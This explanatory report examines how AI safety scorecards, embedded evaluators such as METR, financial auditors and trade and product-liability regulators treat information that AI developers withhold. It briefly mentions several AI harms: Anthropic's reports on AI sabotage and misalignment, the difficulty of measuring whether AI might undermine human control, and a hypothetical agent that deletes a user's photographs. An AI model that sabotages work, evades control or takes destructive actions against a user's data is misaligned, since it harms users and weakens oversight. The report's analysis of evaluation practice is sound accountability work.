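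On the remaining questions in the AI Safety Index, the experts have to interpret silence themselves, and they don't always agree. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies still got an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although the experts cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower. The grade covers more than whistleblowing, so the difference doesn't prove that the experts penalised silence more than misconduct.

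The institute tries to correct for one harmless reason that a company may publish few safety commitments. Companies in the United States often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies pay more attention to official standards and draft rules. The institute therefore gives the experts a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they don't assume a company with few public commitments ignores safety.

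Disclosure can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal deployment earlier. The other companies avoided that criticism by saying nothing. OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, so its openness doesn't seem to have hurt its score much.

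### Companies that answered and companies that didn't

Filling in the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing, so a company that ignores the survey can lose credit on that indicator as well as any credit its answers would have earned. The table shows how the nine companies responded to the two indexes.

| Company | Wrote its own report for the 2025 Transparency Index | Answered the 2026 AI Safety Index survey | AI Safety Index score |
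|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No (as Zhipu AI) | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No (as Alibaba) | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | No | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered the survey scored 1.83 on average, and the four that didn't scored 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

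The survey indicator can't account for a gap of 1.25 points. If the experts weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, ignoring the survey would lower a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points. Even if they had based the whole information-sharing grade on the survey, ignoring it would lower the score by at most about 0.72, because that grade is only a sixth of the total. They seem to have given the survey little weight. Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

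Answering the survey may have helped companies indirectly by giving the experts more to credit. Most companies don't publish a whistleblowing policy, for instance, so a company that described its policy in its answers could get credit for something outsiders would otherwise have missed. Companies that didn't answer could therefore score lower even without an indicator that penalized them for it.

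But the companies that answered the survey also got better grades for current harms, which their answers could hardly affect. Those grades rest mainly on outside researchers' tests of the models and on publicly reported incidents. Converted back into numbers, they average roughly 1.8 for the companies that answered and roughly 0.6 for the others, about the same gap as in the overall scores. The most likely explanation is that companies with more safety work, more staff or more concern for their reputation are both better at safety and more willing to fill in surveys.

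xAI's record is tempting as a before-and-after test. It had answered the previous survey, ignored this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. However, the experts also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI might well have dropped if it had answered every question.

The table also shows why a missing reply shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of a company. Anthropic has the highest safety score of the nine but didn't write a report for the 2025 Transparency Index, though it discussed its draft scores with the team at length. Z.ai never replied to the Transparency Index team but answered the later survey. An evaluator who had seen only the first request might have misjudged either company's willingness to talk.

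Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI neither wrote a report for the 2025 Transparency Index nor answered the 2026 survey. A blanket policy of ignoring questionnaires doesn't explain both gaps for three of them, because Mistral wrote a report for the 2024 index, xAI answered the institute's previous survey, and DeepSeek responded to its draft scores in 2025.

### Ratings of published documents

Some scorecards avoid part of the problem by rating published documents. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks, but its own experts assign the grades.

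Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework, and each got a D- or an F in that area. These low grades are easier to defend than low grades for an undisclosed practice, because a framework is partly meant to let outsiders hold a company to its promises, and they can't do that if it is unpublished. An unpublished framework might still guide staff well, so a low grade doesn't show that a company has no internal rules. The experts raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

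AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. The institute uses the project's list of safety research that companies have published. A company that keeps its research private gets no credit on such a list, so the list is better for measuring what a company contributes to the field than how much it knows. The list can also miss published research, which could make a company appear to do none. AI Lab Watch last updated its site in September 2025 and doesn't cover every company in the index, so the institute added newer research and the missing companies itself.

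The AI Agent Index covers individual products. Of the 30 AI agents it examined, only four had safety documents of their own. The other 26 aren't necessarily untested, because an agent may run on a model whose developer has published safety tests. But a buyer who wants to know how a particular agent behaves, with its own tools and permissions, will usually have no such document to read.

### Is the no-credit rule a good one?

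The no-credit rule is simple. Evaluators don't have to estimate how often well-run developers refuse to answer, which nobody knows. Two people applying the rule separately will usually reach the same result, and developers can see in advance what they will lose by not answering.

Giving no credit for unanswered questions also makes it hard for developers to raise their scores by staying silent. Suppose a developer follows six of ten good practices. If the evaluator leaves unanswered questions out of the grade, the developer can refuse to discuss the four practices it lacks and score six out of six. Under the no-credit rule, it scores six out of ten whether it admits the gaps or hides them.

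On a scorecard that awards points for good practice, a developer gains nothing by admitting a gap. The Transparency Index avoids this by awarding the point for any adequate answer, but this makes its scores a weaker measure of how well companies behave. Whether scoring rules lead companies to disclose more is partly a question for the economic theory of disclosure.

If a scorecard gives credit only for what developers publish, they can game it by exaggerating their oversight. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are true. An exaggerated claim may then earn credit, while a careful developer that won't make a claim it can't yet support gets none. Assessors with inside access, such as METR, may be able to check such claims, but scorecard publishers usually can't.

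The most serious objection is that the rule gives the same score to a developer that doesn't do something and one that doesn't say whether it does. Wan and colleagues report that only four of 13 companies both evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Google wasn't one of the four, but a zero for "evaluates and publishes" doesn't mean that a company didn't evaluate its model. The experts behind the AI Safety Index placed Google DeepMind among the three leaders in risk assessment and credited it with documented evaluations. The two indexes covered different models in different years, so they don't contradict each other.

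The more well-run developers refuse to disclose, the more often it would be wrong to read a zero as weak oversight. In the earlier invented example, 69 of 100 developers wouldn't say how much of their pipeline people review, and 42 of those 69 had good oversight. Giving all 69 a zero is a consistent way to score disclosure, but telling readers that all 69 have weak oversight would be wrong in 61% of cases.

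Publishers can keep the rule and still avoid much of the confusion. They can use different marks for "no" and "not disclosed", print any reason the developer gave for withholding an answer, and add a second total that shows what the developer would score if every undisclosed practice turned out to be good. A developer that earns seven points and refuses one question out of ten would score between seven and eight. One that earns four points and refuses the other six questions would score between four and ten, and readers could see that the scorecard measures very little of its safety. Ranking developers by the lower number would stop them from gaining by withholding answers.

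## What do assessors with inside access do when something is kept back?

Scorecard publishers rely on what developers have published or reported in a questionnaire. Assessors with inside access can read internal records and question staff, but they seldom see everything and can't always publish what they have seen. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI assessors, and they have the most developed rules for it.

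### How auditors report missing evidence

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105 cover what auditors write when they can't confirm without reservation that a company's accounts are fair.

Auditors have a scope limitation when they can't get evidence they need. This may be nobody's fault, as when a fire destroys the stock records, or managers may cause it, such as by forbidding the auditor to ask a customer how much it owes. Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks the managers to lift such a restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere, perhaps by checking whether the customer later paid. If the auditor finds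 enough evidence this way, the restriction doesn't affect the audit opinion.

If it doesn't work, the auditor considers how much the gap could matter. A possible error is material if it could reasonably influence decisions people base on the accounts. Its effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. The opinion also depends on whether the auditor has found an error or only lacks evidence.

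| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor confirms that the accounts are fair except for a specified matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion on them. The auditor has to explain the reason in both cases. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong, and auditors give one only when they have evidence of it. Missing evidence therefore can't justify an adverse opinion, although a court can draw an adverse inference from it.

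Suppose an assessor following the auditors' rules is checking an AI developer's claim that its internal agents are under effective oversight. If the developer shows everything except one small team's review records, the assessor could confirm the claim except for that team. If the developer withholds the monitoring logs for all its agents, the assessor would give no opinion. The assessor also couldn't soften this by praising one part of the company's oversight, because an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts may not give a clean opinion on some of the items in it.

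Auditors take a restriction on their work more seriously when managers impose it. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. Under ISA 705, if the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal. A restriction can also lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud. Auditors act on this suspicion by investigating further or leaving, but they don't report it as a finding.

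Near the end of an audit, managers sign statements that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, recorded all transactions and given the auditor all the relevant information. Under the auditing standard ISA 580, these statements aren't sufficient evidence by themselves, but if managers refuse to provide them, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, because the refusal casts doubt on everything else the managers supplied and could therefore affect the accounts as a whole.

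An AI assessor could ask the developer to sign a statement that it has shown the assessor all its records on human review of the training pipeline. A developer that had hidden any of these records would have to refuse or lie in writing. An honest developer might also refuse if its lawyers feared liability for an overlooked file, so the request should allow for honest mistakes.

Auditors can avoid assuming the worst partly because they don't have to reach a verdict. Unlike a judge, who must decide for one side, an auditor can decline to give assurance and leave lenders and investors to react. They usually react badly, so the company has a strong incentive to produce the evidence. AI developers have much less to fear from an assessor who declines to vouch for them, since most customers don't ask for an assessor's opinion.

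### What four companies showed METR

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

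METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but they had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It later said that the depth of access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

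The public report includes a redaction statement, in which METR confirms that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. This is similar to an auditor's exception, and readers learn much more from it than they would from an unexplained gap.

However, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note. Auditors also ignore gaps they consider immaterial, but they have a definition of materiality to apply, and in the US the PCAOB inspects their work. Nobody has a comparable role in checking how METR decided which redactions to note.

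METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful to a buyer choosing between them. If one of the four companies had much weaker oversight than the others, the public might not be able to tell which.

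A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation, which seems right for a voluntary pilot. A company might feel more pressure if customers could see that its three main competitors had taken part and it had refused, but METR's terms made a refusal easy to hide.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could therefore read METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay. The public knows that four companies stayed, but METR doesn't say in its summary whether any others joined and then left.

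Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten companies join an exercise like this one. Six receive good private reports and four receive bad ones, and three of those four then leave. The public report covers the remaining seven companies, one of which did badly, so readers see a failure rate of 14% when the rate among all ten was 40%.

If the assessor announced the departures, readers would have good reason to suspect the three companies that left. When it doesn't announce them, readers can't tell those companies from ones that were never invited, so they can't count the departures against them.

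The assessor can keep a company's exit secret only if it never says whether any company has left, even when none has. If it announced every time that all the companies had stayed, readers would know from a missing announcement that at least one had left.

METR still had a reason to offer the option. It was asking companies to show sensitive material to an outsider under a process with no established template, and some might have refused if backing out meant public embarrassment. A biased report is probably better than no report if readers know about the bias. METR disclosed the exit terms, and it writes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

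One improvement would be to publish the list of participants before anyone sees the results, so that companies could still leave but others would notice. Financial auditing already has a rule with this effect. A US-listed company that loses or dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor.

Repeating the exercise would also make it harder for a company to drop out quietly. Four companies are now on record as participants, so people would notice if one were missing next time, though they couldn't tell whether it had refused, left or never been invited. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report seems to have appeared by the end of November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives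 METR's latest capability results, but these cover public models. The inside assessment that METR published earlier that month covers only Anthropic.

### When the assessor has seen more than its readers

An assessor can have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to share it. METR has often been in this position when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it read both the full and the redacted versions of a report on sabotage by AI models, and METR (2025) judged that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later sabotage report against four criteria, including their scope. Both reviews at least gave readers the opinion of an assessor that knew what had been redacted.

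In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Like an auditor who withholds assurance, METR was criticising the case for safety, not finding that the risk was high.

The terms of these reviews vary. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. However, the reviewers saw relatively little, because they relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

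In November, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

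METR's best guess is that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress comes from the company's use of its own AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can't judge AI developers from published information alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They want auditors to read the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as auditors do in other industries. People who read a financial audit don't see the company's ledgers, so it isn't obviously a problem if readers of an AI audit can't see the confidential material.

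Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside assessors but worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She thinks that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others can't examine.

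Cotra's argument fits the November assessment well. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. If people who have seen all the evidence disagree about it, an outside expert who saw it might well reach a different conclusion. Relying on an assessor's word is easier to justify for something simple, such as the share of pipeline changes that people review, because two careful assessors with the same records should get nearly the same number.

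Even when readers can't check an assessor's evidence, the assessor may notice that a company is more confident in public than in private. Brinsa, a consultant, reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

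METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version wasn't necessarily false, but people who read only that version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. An evaluator should therefore ask a company for its best estimate and how uncertain it is about that estimate.

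### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors assume less, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation, whereas lower-level audits mainly support conclusions about particular systems. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would significantly affect the result.

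The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. Nobody can audit at the third or fourth level yet.

Higher levels of assurance require more access, so a company that withholds records limits the level an audit can reach. Suppose a developer tells an auditor that experts review 60% of its pipeline changes but won't show the records. The auditor has to take the figure on trust and can't offer much assurance about human review, even if the rest of the audit is thorough. The low level of assurance doesn't suggest that the figure is wrong.

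Assurance levels give readers more detail than a clean, qualified or disclaimed opinion, but they can also mislead. A level describes how deep an audit went, not what it found. If a developer withheld most of its records, passed a first-level audit and then advertised that independent auditors had cleared it, many customers wouldn't know how limited the audit had been. Auditors should state the level next to every conclusion, along with what the company declined to show them.

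A developer can also limit an assessment by allowing too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as one of three kinds of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. It notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities and raise fewer false alarms, because they can use better methods and repeat their tests. A clean result from a few days of testing is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a month's work.

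Information can also go missing after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, a developer couldn't keep citing a favourable audit of its monitoring while refusing to tell the auditor what it had since changed.

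Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors publish redacted reports if the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, received the full version. The public would still depend on the auditor's judgement, but some people with authority over the company could check that judgement.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to give outside evaluators a place inside the company and let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase specifies who decides what is confidential, and the companies and evaluators soon disagreed about that.

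According to unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October because they feared leaks to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in some of its talks. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval of whole reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

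OpenAI had recently used stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had. They expected more transparency in future. Until evaluators can disclose that a summary was redacted, readers can't tell whether the company removed anything, even the most important part.

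Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact confidential details from their work, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR's six embedded employees are in the third tier, which has the deepest access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

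Even METR can't see customers' data or legally privileged material. Details of model architecture are also off limits by default, because evaluators may work for other companies too. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them after an internal review when the risks justify it. Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories it fixed in advance. METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, and it has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report.

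The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier ones.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, published in May 2026 | Withhold approval for non-public facts, or leave silently | Whether any were important to its conclusions |
| Pilot at OpenAI with Redwood, July to August | Redact a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
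| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October | Veto or redact the review | That Anthropic made none |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, November | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made them, and whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Redact narrow categories, without a veto | That METR disagrees with them |

The embedded team's terms are the best of these for readers, but they don't make METR independent of Anthropic. Anthropic chose its evaluator and can presumably choose another later. Evaluators worry about this even when nobody threatens them. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually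 got and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

Money raises a similar problem. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work, although the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence among an evaluator's needs. The fees give Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even though a firm that large may not depend on them.

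Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that proposes minimum conditions, including control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Until companies accept a common standard, readers can learn very little from the phrase "embedded evaluator", so an evaluator's report needs to include the terms under which the evaluator worked.

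### When the evaluator won't disclose its criteria

Evaluators can withhold information too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House after Axios reported on 4 August 2026 that the government wouldn't publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Axios reported that the public wouldn't learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria evaluators would use or how they would reach their conclusions.

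The Cato Institute accepts that the government should keep secret any details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. It sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. It also warns that secrecy may lead people to suspect favouritism if the government approves a model and political hostility if it doesn't.

This criticism is persuasive for the same reason that security is a poor excuse for a developer to withhold everything. Some details of a test would help an attacker or let a developer prepare for the exact questions, but a general description of what the test measures wouldn't. Without that description, outsiders can't estimate how often a developer with weak oversight would pass, so they learn very little from a pass. If a developer declines to answer a scorecard's question about human review because the government has already tested its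 models, the scorecard's publisher can't find out whether the government asked about human review.

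## What can regulators do when a company does not answer?

A regulator can often order a company to answer, which neither a scorecard's publisher nor an invited assessor can do. If the company still refuses, a fine punishes the refusal but doesn't give the regulator the missing information. AI laws mostly rely on fines, but some older areas of law address this problem by attaching other consequences to a refusal. US trade officials use other figures in place of the missing ones, European courts will have to presume that a product was defective, and US drug law bars the sale of medicines from a factory that keeps inspectors out.

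### Missing figures in anti-dumping cases

A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. If a pasta maker charges $1.10 for a packet in Italy and $1.00 for the same packet in the United States, its dumping margin is 10%. When dumping harms American producers, the US Department of Commerce sets a duty based on the margin. The department has no power to subpoena the company's records abroad, so it has to request the prices through questionnaires, much as a scorecard's publisher requests information.

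*Determinations on basis of facts available*, section 1677e of title 19 of the U.S. Code, sets the rule for companies that don't answer. The U.S. Department of Commerce first considers whether it lacks necessary information. If it does, it must decide using "the facts otherwise available", whether the company withheld the information, missed a deadline, obstructed the investigation or sent figures that nobody can verify, or the information doesn't exist. If an answer is deficient, Commerce normally has to tell the company and give it a chance to correct the answer.

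Commerce may choose facts unfavourable to the company only if it also finds that the company "failed to cooperate by not acting to the best of its ability". In Nippon Steel v. United States (2003), the Federal Circuit took this to mean that a company must do the most it can. Commerce doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything, and poor record-keeping is no excuse. US federal courts are more lenient about lost electronic records, since losing them through carelessness can't justify an adverse inference.

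Commerce has to take an adverse rate from the petition that started the case, an earlier decision or something else on the record. The petition comes from American competitors, who have an interest in making the dumping look bad. When Commerce relies on secondary information like this, it must corroborate that information from independent sources as far as practicable.

### De Cecco's pasta

In *F.lii De Cecco Di Filippo Fara S. Martino S.p.a. v. United States* (2000), the Federal Circuit had to decide how far an adverse rate may depart from the truth. De Cecco, an Italian pasta maker, hadn't fully cooperated with an investigation, so Commerce gave it a margin of 46.67%, the average of the range alleged at the start of the case. But other Italian companies had cooperated, and their verified margins were much lower.

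| Margin | Rate |
|---|---|
| The rate from the petition, which Commerce gave De Cecco | 46.67% |
| The highest verified rate of any cooperating company | 24.31% |
| The average for producers of cheaper pasta | 16.71% |
| The rate for companies that Commerce hadn't examined | 12.09% |
| Two producers of expensive pasta, like De Cecco | 2.80% and 0.67% |

The trade court found the petition's figure "thoroughly discredited" and suggested 24.31%. Commerce applied that rate but appealed, and lost. The Federal Circuit held that an adverse rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the company's actual rate, with "some built-in increase intended as a deterrent". The judges reasoned that a higher rate would always deter more, so Congress must have required corroboration to keep Commerce from setting unrealistic rates. They thought 24.31%, which was nearly nine times the higher of the two rates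 for companies like De Cecco, was an ample deterrent.

Commerce had also asked for another chance to corroborate the 46.67% rate, using a new analysis of data it already had. The court refused, because agencies would have less reason to check a rate before imposing it if they could do so after losing in court. Evaluators could be similarly tempted to publish a harsh conclusion about a silent developer and look for support only once somebody objects.

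In 2015, Congress gave Commerce much more freedom to choose an adverse rate. Commerce may now apply any margin from any stage of the same case, including the highest, after considering the circumstances that led it to draw an adverse inference. It doesn't have to corroborate a margin it applied at another stage, estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the company's "alleged commercial reality". Commerce must still corroborate a figure from a petition where practicable, but it is now largely free to set an adverse rate without trying to approximate the true one.

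An AI regulator could use either version of the rule. In a hypothetical case, four developers prove that human experts review 70%, 55%, 40% and 25% of the changes to their training pipelines, and a fifth refuses to answer. The regulator could substitute the average, 47.5%, as a neutral figure, or 25% as an adverse one. If a competitor alleged that the fifth developer reviews only 2%, the regulator would need some independent support for that figure. Following De Cecco, it would also ask which of the four the fifth developer most resembles, but under the 2015 rules it could use 25% without making that comparison.

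The regulator could reasonably use 25% to decide how often to inspect the developer, just as Commerce uses its figure to set a duty. But if it published 25% as the share of changes that the developer reviews, readers would mistake it for a measurement.

### What refusing costs an exporter

A 2006 report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, compared duty rates on 25 products. Between 1980 and 2004, the US Commerce Department had imposed duties on each product from both China and at least one market economy. About half of the market-economy companies that Commerce fully investigated cooperated, and their rates averaged about 17%. The other half did not cooperate and received adverse rates averaging about 77%.

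The companies that refused may have been dumping more, so that 60-point gap doesn't measure the penalty for refusing. A company that expects honest answers to produce a 100% margin would pay less by saying nothing and accepting the 77% rate. GAO also ran a regression (a statistical method for separating several effects) and found that adverse inferences raised rates substantially after accounting for factors such as product type. But nobody knew the uncooperative companies' real margins, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. GAO's models also left about half of the variation in rates unexplained.

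According to the official explanation of the 1994 version of the law, reproduced by the U.S. Court of International Trade, adverse inferences are meant to ensure that a company doesn't do better by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating. Commerce should therefore consider how much a company might benefit from refusing. This can be hard to reconcile with De Cecco. If Commerce sets the adverse rate near its best estimate, the companies with the most to hide may still gain by refusing. If it always uses the highest rate available, it will sometimes charge a company many times its true margin.

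*US Anti-Dumping Practices Evolving against Market Economies* (Kim and Roh, 2022) finds that margins for companies from market economies increased greatly after the 2015 law. Its case studies concern other ways Commerce uses its discretion, such as how it treats distorted markets, so we can't attribute the rise to adverse inferences alone.

Companies that never refused anything can also receive adverse rates. GAO describes a violet pigment case in which Commerce gave the three Chinese companies it investigated rates of about 6%, 27% and 45%. Other known producers didn't respond, and Commerce set a rate of about 218% for everyone else in China. It treated China as a nonmarket economy, where it assumes that the government controls all exporters unless they show otherwise. For India, a market economy, Commerce gave two companies rates of about 10% and 50%, and the rest got a weighted average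 of about 27%.

Something similar can happen in a market economy. In the Federal Circuit's *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. US* (2024), a case about steel nails from Taiwan, the companies that the Commerce Department selected for examination all failed to cooperate and received a rate of 78.17%. Commerce then used that figure to set the rate for companies it hadn't selected. The courts allowed this, but it would be a poor model for judging AI developers, because three large developers' refusal to describe their oversight is very little evidence about a fourth that nobody asked.

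### A presumption that the product is defective

Product liability law lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a directive from 1985. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new directive covers software however customers get it, including through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

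Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists this as one of three situations that lead to the presumption. Another is that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant can always try to disprove the presumption.

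The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so this example is invented. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy the family photographs on her computer, and it deletes them. Destroying personal data counts as damage under the directive. She shows the court the agent's activity log and complaints from other users. The court orders the developer to produce its tests of how the agent handles files, but the developer refuses.

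The court now presumes that the agent was defective. The woman still has to prove that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss. Article 10 can also help her with causation, for instance if the loss is typical of the defect. The developer can win by proving that the agent worked safely and did exactly what she told it to do.

The presumption concerns the product, so it wouldn't establish that the developer's oversight was weak. A court could presume that a company's agent was defective if the company refused to hand over its test results, even if its code review was excellent. Legal 500 notes that only individuals can claim. If an AI agent damaged a business's systems, the business would have to sue under other laws. If a developer uses a model only internally and it harms nobody outside the company, outsiders are unlikely to have a claim that could lead to a disclosure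 order.

Article 9 also covers only evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), this includes documents that the defendant would have to create by compiling what it has. A developer with complete review logs therefore couldn't easily withhold the number of changes people had reviewed by saying it had never counted them. It is less clear that the presumption would apply if the developer had deleted the logs years earlier. Matheson advises companies to review how they keep records so they can find important safety evidence when they need it.

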